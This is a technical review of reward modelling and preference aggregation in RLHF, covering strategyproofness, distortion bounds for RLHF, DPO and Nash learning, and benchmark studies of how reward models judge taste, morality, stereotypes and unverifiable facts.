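In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study a setting where the developer knows which annotator gave each label and estimates a separate reward function for each annotator. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can ever get a policy they like better by misreporting. They show that two existing methods for diverse preferences are not strategyproof. In their worst case, one annotator who disagrees with all the others exaggerates a preference about a feature nobody cares about, and this makes the resulting policy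 almost worthless to the group.

With k annotators, the average benefit of a fully strategyproof method is, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, by which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options, and either can be terrible for everyone else.

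As a compromise, Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the annotators' estimated reward weights for each feature. An annotator who exaggerates can shift the median only as far as the next annotator's estimate, whereas they could shift an average without limit. The incentive to lie shrinks as each annotator labels more pairs, so the guarantee requires many labels from every annotator. It also assumes that the policy can adjust each feature independently.

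*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) sets aside the problem of estimating preferences and asks which rules are strategyproof once people have reported them. It assumes that each person's benefit is a weighted sum of known features. One strategyproof rule is to hold a separate vote on each question the system will face, counting only which option each person prefers, so that nobody gains by exaggerating. Another is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows their wishes. The Pell Grant policy with β = 1 is an example, since it gives O 80% of the time and P 20% of the time. Its mean benefit is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.04, which is better than always giving O and about half as good as always giving P.

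These proofs don't show how often annotators actually misreport. A contractor who labels hundreds of pairs a day may neither know the rule nor care about the outcome, but an organised group with access to a chatbot's public feedback button might do both. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda, or richer feedback than a single choice. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that reward truthful answers even when nobody can check them, although Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

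### How much benefit users can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by a ratio that they call distortion. It divides the average benefit of the best possible policy by the average benefit of the policy that training produces, and takes the worst case over all populations of users:

$$\text{distortion}=\sup_{\text{populations}}\frac{\text{mean benefit of the best policy}}{\text{mean benefit of the trained policy}}$$

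A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the benefit they could have had. Always giving O in the Pell Grant example loses a factor of 2/0.8 = 2.5. If the grant were worth 1,000 to those who need it, the factor would be 250, so the factor can grow without limit as long as people always vote for what is better for them.

Gölz and colleagues derive a limit by assuming that people's inconsistent choices are informative. Person i's benefit from an answer x, written u_i(x), lies between 0 and 1, and they choose x over y with probability σ(η(u_i(x) − u_i(y))). This is the Bradley-Terry model applied to individuals, and the constant η measures how reliably they choose what is better for them. Their example is a user who picks the worst possible answer over the best in 1% of comparisons, which makes η about 4.6.

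Inconsistent choices help because they reveal how strongly people feel. In a rescaled version of the Pell Grant example, P is worth 1 to the minority and O is worth 0.1 to the majority. With η = 4.6, the majority hardly care and choose O only 61% of the time, while the minority choose P 99% of the time, so P now wins with 50.8% of the votes. This result depends on people with weak preferences choosing inconsistently. A student who would slightly rather not read about the grant may well vote against it every time, and if the whole majority did so, O would win again.

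Gölz and colleagues compare three training methods under this assumption. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) follows the usual sequence of training a reward model and then using it to train the policy by reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. In their analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

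Nash learning from human feedback has no scores at all. It uses a model of which answer people would prefer in each pair, and looks for the policy π whose answers do best against the toughest competing policy π′:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

In practice, developers approximate Nash learning by training the policy against versions of itself. If one answer beats every other by majority vote, Nash learning always gives that answer. Otherwise, it mixes several. For example, three equal groups might rank three toasts A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent this cycle, and Nash learning gives each toast a third of the time. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the number of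 annotators grows, at least for preferences with no particular structure.

| Method | Distortion without a limit on drift | Distortion with a limit on drift |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About η/2 for large η; 2.34 at η = 4.6 | The same |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about η for large η, and at most of order η²; no more than 5.5 at η = 4.6 | Can grow exponentially with η |
| Best possible with one comparison per user | About η/2 for large η | No better |

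No method can beat Nash learning's guarantee if each user makes only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a population in which a few people strongly prefer one answer and everyone else slightly prefers the others. They balance the numbers so that every pair of answers splits 50–50, which makes it impossible to find the answer that the few strongly prefer. Collecting more information from each person may help. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to work out what kinds of preferences exist in the population. They also report that the time people take to decide gives information about how strongly they feel.

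Nash learning does not recover how strongly people prefer one option over another when they vote consistently. It would choose O in the original Pell Grant example, as RLHF does, and A in the toast example, because a majority prefers each of these options.

The exponential loss for RLHF comes from a problem like that of toast C. In the example that Gölz and colleagues construct, a third answer appears in most of the training comparisons, but the policy hardly ever writes it and isn't allowed to change enough to start. The scores of the other two answers still depend mainly on how they compare with this irrelevant one. A tiny minority's votes against the third answer are enough to raise the worse answer's score above the better one's, so the policy learns to write the worse answer.

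Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that this is due to the mismatch between the training comparisons and the policy's own answers, not to RLHF itself. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The new paper analyses a version of RLHF that clips the rewards, and shows that if the comparisons come from the starting policy, distortion grows only in proportion to η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. It concludes that distortion stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This makes RLHF look much better for developers who collect fresh comparisons of their own model's answers, but less so for those who reuse a public dataset of other models' answers.

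### Guarantees for subgroups

Good average performance can hide poor results for one group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the population as a whole but not each group within it. They propose a method that gives different mixtures of answers to different groups of users. Because groups overlap (a user may be a parent, a nurse and a Spanish speaker), training a separate policy for every combination would split the data too finely. Their method instead keeps one mixture for each group, combines those of the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after that user's single comparison. With enough data, every group gets the same guarantee that Nash learning gives the population, measured against the best single mixture for that group.

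They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training. The worst-off group got about 93% of the benefit of its best fixed mixture (a distortion of 1.08), compared with 78% under Nash learning (1.28). Coffee is an easy case, and the simulated comparisons followed the same Bradley-Terry assumption as the proof.

The developer also has to list the groups in advance and know who belongs to them. In the Pell Grant example, if the assistant were given each student's income, income would no longer be hidden context, and the assistant could give every student the answer they need. The mean benefit would be 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, more than any single answer provides. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy, distributional preference learning, that works without this information by predicting a spread of scores for each answer.

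### Choosing the rule and the voters

It is not much of an objection to Borda that it sometimes disappoints people. A policy that gives everyone the same answer has to strike some compromise, and Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies two classic theorems to show that no rule will satisfy everyone's reasonable demands. By Kenneth Arrow's theorem, no way of merging rankings of three or more options meets a short list of basic fairness conditions. By Amartya Sen's, a rule that works for all possible preferences and respects unanimous ones can't also give two people the final say over their own private matters. So the question is which rule to accept. For people who always vote for what is better for them, the rules in this section give these results:

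| Rule | Pell Grant | Wedding toast |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry on all votes (Borda) | O | B |
| Bradley-Terry on majority labels (Copeland) | O | A |
| Nash learning | O | A |
| Random dictatorship | O 80%, P 20% | A 60%, B 40% |
| Highest mean benefit | P | Unknown from rankings alone |

Maximising the mean is also a value judgement, because it ignores how benefits are distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The means are equal, but many people would consider the first answer fairer. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise the mean while capping the harm to any person or group, but someone still has to choose the cap.

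Developers could at least choose the voting rule openly. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda and Copeland both need only the vote shares for each pair. A developer could train a model to predict those shares and then apply either rule, without collecting new labels or retraining the model. The usual loss combines estimation with the choice of rule, so the developer gets Borda by default.

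Whoever recruits the annotators has just as much influence. If more than half of the annotators in the Pell Grant example had come from low-income families, P would have won under Borda, Copeland and Nash learning.

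## How reward models score taste and moral values

A trained reward model may score taste poorly whichever voting rule the developer chooses. Ordinary benchmarks can hide this because the better answer in a pair is often also the more accurate one. To measure taste separately from accuracy, researchers need pairs in which both answers are correct.

### Creative writing

Ying, Li and colleagues first released WritingPreferenceBench in 2025 and describe it in *Beyond Correctness* (2026). It contains 1,800 such pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese. Two creative-writing instructors outlined the tasks, which include a product review and a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator. Twenty language models wrote five texts for each task, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of the texts for bad grammar, factual errors or straying from the task.

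Eleven annotators took eight hours of training, which included discussing their disagreements over 50 practice examples. They then scored texts from 0 (unusable) to 3 (good enough to publish). A pair of texts entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and their lengths did not differ too much.

This makes it mainly a test of shared taste. The annotators learned a common standard before they started, and pairs without a majority were excluded. Some contested pairs remain because a two-to-one vote was enough to keep a pair, but disagreement among readers can't explain most of a bad score.

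The scores were bad. Four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% and 14 LLM judges averaged 53.9%, barely better than guessing. The paper contrasts this with 81.8% for generative reward models. But that figure comes from one generative model on the English pairs, and the other two did much worse:

| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |
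| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |

The table gives little support to Ying and colleagues' suggestion that judging writing may require written reasoning. All three generative models reason in writing, but only RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B stands out. On the English pairs, the best scalar model did as well as the second-best generative one. Among the LLM judges, the ability to reason at length had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.08). Something else about RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, such as its starting model or training data, probably matters more.

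The table also lists identical English scores for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B in all eight genres, even in the January 2026 revision, so at least one of the rows is almost certainly wrong. AceMath is also an odd choice for this test, because its developers built it to score mathematics. Leaving out both English rows raises the scalar average only to 54.7%, so the broad result still holds.

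The preferred and rejected texts are only loosely matched in length. In English, the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although a few very long texts account for much of the gap (the medians are 962 and 792). A reward model that favors longer texts might gain a few points from this difference. Testing a baseline that always picks the longer text would show the size of this effect.

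The paper also stresses that each model's accuracy varies widely between genres. AceMath-7B scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, so that genre seems to have only 11 pairs. Random guessing on 11 pairs would give a score of 18.2% or lower, or 81.8% or higher, about once in 15 attempts. One or two of the 21 models tested should therefore get such a score by chance.

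The LLM judges' scores on English scripts are harder to explain by luck. Thirteen of the 14 judges scored below 50%, and their average was about 32%, while two of the scalar models scored 65% and 78% on the same pairs. Although there are only about 23 of these pairs, the judges seem to share some preference that conflicts with the annotators', and the scores don't show what that preference is.

All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Models can also learn shared taste, since reward models trained on people's choices between stories do far better than chance.

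### Everyday choices between acceptable answers

*User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) covers more ordinary requests. It uses 10,794 votes from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots, limited to creative and practical requests that didn't depend on technical accuracy. Two annotators reread 50 of the answer pairs and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of them.

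Jia and colleagues then tested seven reward models whose scores on RewardBench 2, which mostly tests correctness, ranged from 59.0% to 84.1%. The same models scored between 60.0% and 68.7% at predicting the users' choices. That range is about a third as wide, but guessing gives about 25% on RewardBench 2 and 50% on the pairs. As a share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, the models cover roughly 45% to 79% on RewardBench 2 and 20% to 37% on the pairs, so the adjusted range is about half as wide. The three best models on RewardBench 2 were also the three best at predicting users' choices, though all three come from the same family, Skywork-Reward-V2.

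None of the models reached 70%, and Jia and colleagues think this is because users split about 70 to 30 on subjective questions. They point to earlier findings that people who label preferences agree 70% to 80% of the time. These two figures don't fit together well. Suppose a share m of users prefers the more popular answer in every pair. A model that always picks the popular answer will match a random user's vote with probability m, while two random users will agree with each other with probability

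$$m^2+(1-m)^2$$

If m is 0.7, two users agree only 58% of the time. For them to agree 70% of the time, m has to be about 0.82, so a perfect model could reach at most 82%. If they agreed 80% of the time, it could reach at most 89%.

The ceiling is lower if users disagree more on some pairs than on others. It can fall to the agreement rate, but only if users are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. The best model's 68.7% could therefore be close to the ceiling or well below it. It's impossible to tell which from this data, because each pair has only one user's vote.

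### What changes when the criterion is stated

Votes on LMArena come without reasons, so Jia and colleagues had GPT-4o read both answers and write two lists of criteria, one that would make the first answer win and one that would make the second win. Each pair of answers became two test questions with opposite correct choices. A judge that ignored the criteria and picked the same answer both times would get half right.

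They also trained what they call customisable reward models on this kind of data, starting from small open Qwen3 models. The results below are for topics that they held out of training:

| Model | Criteria favour the user's choice | Criteria favour the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 86.2% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4.1, untrained | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| Customisable model (4B), scoring each answer separately | 78.4% | 76.0% |
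| Customisable model (4B), comparing the two answers | 97.0% | 97.5% |

Without criteria, the untrained Qwen3-4B picked the user's choice 59.5% of the time, and training it on the votes alone raised this to only 64.6%. So most of the improvement comes from giving the model the criteria.

The test is easier than real use because GPT-4o wrote the criteria after seeing both answers. If one answer is long and detailed and the other is brief, it might write "prefers in-depth analysis", and the judge only has to match that description to the longer text. Real users usually describe what they want before they see any answers, and they may leave out what decides their vote. When the researchers replaced some criteria with opposing ones, GPT-4.1's score fell to 72.1%. The customisable model still scored 93.5%, but its training had included the same kind of interference.

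The last two rows show that comparing two answers directly works much better here than scoring each one separately, perhaps because "more detailed" only means something relative to another answer. This matters for reinforcement learning, where a developer who needs a separate score for each answer would have to use the weaker method.

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) put the preference in the prompt, as a user might. They had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 tasks that varied in how formal, concise, technical, objective and structured they were. For each answer, a language model wrote a prompt that should make that answer the only suitable one. For a task about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers.

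Even when the prompt stated the preference, the best of 24 set-ups chose the suitable answer over an unsuitable one only 70.0% of the time. The highest accuracy at picking the suitable answer out of all four was 49.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. Size made little difference among the best set-ups, where a scalar model with 8 billion parameters (Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B) and an LLM judge with 235 billion (Qwen3-235B) scored within 0.2 points of each other on both measures.

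Some of these errors may come from wrong labels. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the instances by hand, but they would need human scores on the same task to show how often exactly one answer fits the prompt. The task may also be hard because some answers are too similar. Accuracy was lower for mathematics and code than for chat, probably because there are fewer ways to vary the style of a correct derivation.

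Zhou and Li also reworded each prompt twice. The scalar model ranked the four answers in the same order for all three wordings 58% of the time, and the LLM judge, which ranked all four at once, did so 16% of the time. This measure is strict, because the prompt determines which answer is right but not the order of the other three. Still, a ranking that changes as often as the judge's depends on more than the user's preference.

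### Moral judgements and stereotypes

Some moral questions are uncontested. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026, first released as *Misaligned by Reward*), Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 reward models and studied five strong ones in detail. In one test, a character in a short story either follows or breaks a social norm. The five models scored the version that followed the norm higher 88% to 95% of the time, although the prompt never mentioned the norm.

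The same models seemed to fail parts of ETHICS, a collection of short moral problems. In the utilitarianism part, the correct answer is the more pleasant of two situations. The models scored between 42% and 56%, but the prompt hadn't mentioned pleasantness. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez changed it to ask for a pleasant situation, accuracy on the standard items rose to between 69% and 79%.

Another part covers common-sense morality. The researchers found that about half of its pairs had joined unrelated texts. Even on properly matched pairs, INF-ORM-70B, the highest-ranked of the five models on RewardBench, scored only 39.4% with the original prompt, compared with 99.6% with clear instructions. The original prompt didn't specify what to score, so a developer who looked only at the first result might have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't make moral judgments.

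Stereotype tests are different because a reward model should have no preference between the options. StereoSet gives a short context with two continuations, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. Skywork-8B, another of the five, leaned in opposite directions on different topics. It picked the continuation against the stereotype for 36% of the pairs about gender, 42% about professions, 57% about race and 60% about religion. These leanings nearly cancelled out in its overall average of 49%. Of 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none significantly preferred the reverse.

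A reward model can also avoid stereotypes in an unhelpful way. InternLM2-7B ranked an irrelevant sentence above a relevant but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs, while the other four models ranked the relevant sentence higher in 87% to 95%. Ghazaryan and Dönmez warn that such a model could rank relevant answers lower in best-of-n. When they explicitly asked for a continuation, however, InternLM2-7B ranked the relevant sentence higher about 87% of the time, so the risk may depend heavily on how the developer words the prompt.

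A reward model that does well on one test of gender bias may do badly on another. Winogender swaps the pronouns in otherwise identical sentences about people at work. ArmoRM-8B scored the female version higher about as often as the male version, but on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that, across 24 reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to be more accurate on the moral and safety tests (rank correlation 0.80) and better at avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52), but not gender (−0.37). The correlations for race and religion disappeared among models built on the same family of language models. They conclude that a reward model's base language model predicts stereotype avoidance better than its benchmark rank does.

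### Leanings from the base model and from factual data

Reward models are trained on a huge amount of text before they are trained on preference labels. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) showed how much of that text's influence can remain after preference training. They had reward models score every token (a word or piece of a word) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama favoured "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

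In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading reward models using 54 prompts and lists of words that psychologists associate with two kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "friends". Reward models based on Llama ranked agency words higher than those based on Gemma, which ranked communion words higher. The original language models had the same leanings before they were turned into reward models.

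To test whether preference data could remove the difference, Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models on the same data with the same settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped changing. The gap mostly closed only with roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

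One-word answers are very different from the paragraphs that reward models usually score, so the size of the effect in normal use is uncertain. But the pattern makes sense, because few preference labels bear on whether love matters more than freedom, and when the labels don't cover a question, the model relies on what it learned earlier. More labels help only if they cover the question. A developer who picks Llama over Gemma for its speed or accuracy also gets Llama's leanings on such questions.

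Training on factual data can also shift a reward model's political leaning. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, trained reward models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets of facts. They had the models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of size and dataset, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. Three existing reward models trained on ordinary preference data also leaned left.

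Fulay and colleagues tested whether the result could be explained by political content in the training data or by phrasing shared between false and right-leaning statements. Political content made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others, and they had removed what they found before training. To check for shared phrasing, they trained a simple model that uses only short runs of words. Its results resembled those of the larger models on only one of the four datasets.

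The researchers left the cause of the left lean open. Left-leaning statements may be true more often on climate change, which could explain part of the strong lean there. That explanation fits less well for labour unions, where the lean was also strong but the disagreement is largely about values. The lean also reversed on taxes and the death penalty. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, so the left-leaning and right-leaning ones may also differ in how moderate or well argued they sound.

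Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined whose opinions reward models match. The study used seven older open models to score the possible answers to 493 questions from US opinion surveys, then converted the scores into percentages. These percentages were closest to the answers of people from the American South and people with less formal education, and the order of the groups was fairly similar across models. The models may not share those groups' opinions, because a model that scores every option about the same will produce nearly even percentages, which resemble the answers of any evenly divided group.

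Elle also tried telling the models which group to answer for. This had little effect, and most models matched a group better without the instruction. Several of the models were very small, so the result may not hold for current ones.

### Telling a missing standard from a shallow cue

If an error comes from a missing standard, stating the standard should remove the error. This largely happened with ETHICS, and with the everyday choices once GPT-4o had written criteria. The inherited leanings also seem to come from a missing standard, because they appear on questions that the labels leave open.

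Errors that remain after someone states the standard are more likely to come from a shallow cue, a surface feature that the model rewards whatever the user wants. In the test by Jia and colleagues, GPT-4.1 was 6.4 points less accurate when the criteria favoured the answer the user had rejected, although the criteria were equally explicit whichever answer they favoured. The model therefore still favoured some feature of the popular answers.

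Reward models' scores can depend on cues that are plainly irrelevant to anyone's values, such as an answer's position in a list. Skywork-8B scored the male version of a Winogender sentence higher 73% of the time, and a clearer instruction reduced this only to 61%. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues examined five strong reward models and found that answer order and the style of particular language models affected their scores. They also found that older problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) persisted.

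The poor scores on creative writing don't fit clearly into either group. The LLM judges' one-line instruction told them to look for creativity, style and emotional resonance, so in one sense it gave them the standard. But the annotators had spent eight hours learning what those words meant in practice, which one line can't convey.

Length and format are harder still, because people do care about them. Jia and colleagues ranked 12 chatbots with an ordinary reward model and then by stated criteria. When the criterion was concise, readable answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved from last to first and DeepSeek-R1 from first to last. The ordinary ranking correlated moderately (0.43) with the ranking for detailed analysis. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards long answers, but it could also mean that most users like detail.

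Format is ambiguous in the same way. The annotators for WritingPreferenceBench marked down texts that followed a rigid template, such as a subheading on every paragraph, but someone following a repair manual may want that structure. If a developer corrects the scores so that length and format no longer count, the model will stop rewarding padding, but it will also stop rewarding detail that people asked for.

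## How reward models judge facts they cannot look up

Writing out the grading standard can fix errors caused by not having one, but it doesn't give the judge the facts it needs to apply that standard. If a developer instructs a judge to prefer answers with the correct opening hours, the judge still has no record of the hours to check the answers against.

Without a source to consult, a reward model can compare a claim only with its parametric knowledge. If that knowledge doesn't cover the claim, the score has to come from something else in the text, such as fluency, detail or a confident tone. Suppose a model recognises the right answer in a share k of pairs. In the rest it picks whichever answer looks better, and that answer is right with probability c. Its accuracy is then

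$$k+(1-k)\,c$$

If c, the model's accuracy on pairs where it doesn't recognise the right answer, is 0.5, then an overall accuracy of 60% means it recognised the right answer in only 20% of pairs. But c can be lower when the true answers are cautious and the false ones precise, because the better-looking answer is then usually wrong. If k, the share of pairs where the model recognises the right answer, is 0.2 and c is 0.3, overall accuracy drops to 44%, which is worse than guessing. Real models also partly remember some facts, so pairs never divide neatly into recognised and unrecognised.

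### The cryptocurrency prices

In the cryptocurrency conversation that Liu and colleagues print, one reply admits to having no live prices and the other lists new ones, such as $0.63 for Tezos and $0.08 for Loopring. DeepSeek-GRM wrote six weighted criteria and commented on how each reply met them:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply without prices | Reply with prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of real-time prices | 30% | Lacking | Good |
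| Guidance on analysis | 20% | Good | Poor |
| Updated table | 15% | Lacking | Good |
| Clarity and structure | 15% | Good | Poor |
| Risk disclosure | 10% | Included | Included |
| Recommended sources | 10% | Included | Included |

The critique credits the second reply with accurate prices, although the prices were not checked, and this is a failure whichever reply deserved to win. It also credits the first reply with a risk disclosure that the reply doesn't contain, a mistake that could have been caught without outside knowledge.

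The final scores don't follow from the critique either. If "good" and "included" earn full marks and everything else earns nothing, the reply with prices wins by 65 to 55, but DeepSeek-GRM scored it 5 and the other reply 7. If the model had followed its own weights, the benchmark would have counted its verdict as correct, even though the verdict relied on prices nobody had checked. Removing the unearned credit for prices and for the risk disclosure puts the reply without prices ahead by 45 to 35. The model also ranked that reply higher, but nothing in the critique explains why.

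The label itself is doubtful. Nothing in the conversation shows the assistant looking anything up, the user said its earlier prices were wrong, and in the second reply the assistant concedes that real-time accuracy is hard to ensure. The printed conversation has no date, so even someone with complete price records couldn't check the figures. Even without a search engine, a judge could have done better by checking whether the conversation showed any way for the assistant to know the prices.

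Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's inability to assess real-time data, and add that the weights may have been unbalanced. Rebalancing the weights would change how much the unchecked claim counts, but it would not let the model check the claim.

The researchers sorted ten wrong verdicts from each benchmark into four classes to look for wider patterns. Apart from labels that their own annotator disputed, they attributed the failures mainly to answers that were too complex or domain-specific, such as those involving counting and pattern matching, and to a lack of expert knowledge that produced false critiques. The criteria were mostly appropriate, but their weights sometimes led to the wrong verdict. In a sample of ten, three errors of one kind would be consistent with a true share of about 7% to 65%. The list also mixes tasks a model can do from the text alone, such as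 counting words, with tasks that need outside facts, such as checking a price, where more care would not help.

### Why the right fact may not be available

Some facts never reach the model. The pharmacy's Sunday hours may appear on a sign in the window and nowhere in the training text.

A reward model can judge less accurately with an outdated fact than with no fact at all. A model trained before an election may score the former prime minister's name above the correct new one because it learned the old name. Its accuracy on such questions could fall to zero. Generating more critiques would mostly repeat the mistake with the same confidence.

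Specialist knowledge is usually in the training text, in textbooks or statutes, but the reward model may recall only part of it or miss how one rule limits another. Annotators without specialist training miss such mistakes too, so a reward model trained on their choices may learn to favour answers that sound expert.

The model also sometimes fails to use knowledge it has. It solves a problem correctly when asked directly, then approves a wrong solution to the same problem. A developer can detect this by asking the model the question before showing it any candidate answers. Looking up the fact would be unnecessary, and might not help if the model also failed to use the result.

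### How far parametric knowledge goes

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models can separate true claims from false ones when they see only the claim. It uses nine datasets and three small models: Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Phi-4-mini. Its main measure is how often a method rates a randomly chosen false claim as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one, where guessing would score 50%.

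| Method | Average result |
|---|---|
| Probability the model assigns to the claim's wording | 68.8% |
| Asking the model to reason and state a score | 72.0% |
| INTRA, a classifier that reads the model's internal states | 73.3% |
| Asking the model, with five search results | 77.5% |
| GPT-4.1, without search | 84.0% |

The first method measures only how expected the words of a claim are, not whether the claim is true. It still scores well above chance because, on familiar subjects, the expected sentence is usually true. Vazhentsev and colleagues then split one dataset by how often people view the Wikipedia page of the person or thing in question. The method improved as the subjects became more popular and failed on the rarest ones. So plausibility can substitute for knowledge mainly on subjects the model probably already knows.

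A judge model can also favor an answer because its wording is familiar. OpenTrain's research overview, *LLM Judges Are Measurement Systems, Not Oracles*, cites a study that linked GPT-4's preference for its own answers to their lower perplexity, which means that the model assigned their wording a higher probability. This preference would raise the score of a false answer in the judge's own style as much as that of a true one.

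GPT-4.1 did better without search results than the small models did with them, so developers can fill some gaps in a judge's knowledge by using a larger model. But a larger model still won't know about the pharmacy, or about anything that changed after its training.

Vazhentsev and colleagues' method, INTRA, trains simple classifiers to predict whether a claim is true from the model's internal states, using a weighted average over the claim's words at several middle layers. With Llama it reached 77.7%, against 74.7% for asking the same model whether the claim was true. With the other two models the advantage was less than one point. At least in Llama's case, the internal states seem to contain information missing from its written verdicts, although INTRA also had the benefit of training on labelled claims.

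When Liu and colleagues built a scalar and a generative reward model on the same language model, the scalar one did better on checkable correctness. This may be partly because a scalar model reads its score from an internal state. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of the questions and answers, while generative ones need stronger reasoning to examine an answer properly, but they didn't test this explanation.

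### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

Reward models usually score answers that are much more complex than a single claim about a city or a celebrity. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) studied longer answers. Financial professionals wrote 160 difficult questions on business and finance, with full answers. Experts then graded the correctness of 1,200 responses from a range of language models, some to these questions and some to a hard part of MT-Bench, an older set of chatbot questions. One finance question asks for a comparison of the cost, equity and consolidation methods of reporting a stake in another company, and an answer that swapped two of the methods would read as smoothly as a correct one.

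LLM judges agreed with the experts more reliably than other automatic grading methods did. But a judge graded the answers to a question better when it could answer that question itself. On its own, this result might only mean that some questions are hard for everyone, both to answer and to grade.

The paper's other main finding makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. Krumdick and colleagues gave judges a reference, an answer to compare each response with. A weaker judge with a good reference written by a person could outperform a stronger judge with a reference written by a language model. The questions were no easier, so the difference came from the information in the references. A machine-written reference reflects the gaps in its model's knowledge. If the model has not learned how the equity method works, for example, its reference will be wrong, and a judge that follows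 it will mark correct answers down.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on PPE Correctness, a benchmark that includes university-level science questions, mathematics problems and other tasks with checkable answers. All the results are for DeepSeek-GRM with 27 billion parameters:

| What the model had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 59.8% |
| The same, adding up the scores from 32 critiques | 60.4% |
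| The same, after a second model filtered out weak critiques | 64.7% |
| The correct answer to the question | 91.6% |

Using thirty-two critiques was barely better than using one. Repetition averages out errors that vary between critiques, so most of these errors must have recurred across them. When the prompt included the correct answer, the model only had to compare two texts, which it could do most of the time. The test doesn't show whether the model lacked the necessary knowledge or could have worked out the answer but failed to.

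Strong results elsewhere don't guarantee much on this benchmark. The scores below are also from Liu and colleagues, and PPE Preference uses people's choices as labels:

| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (scalar) | 94.1% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 67.1% | 57.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 65.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.8% | 66.1% | 59.8% |
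| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | 86.0% | 64.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B (scalar) | 81.7% | 68.3% | 66.7% |

A developer who chose from this table by RewardBench score would get the model that is worst at judging correctness. The two scalar models have the highest and lowest values in the last column, so a reward model's type alone doesn't determine how well it judges correctness.

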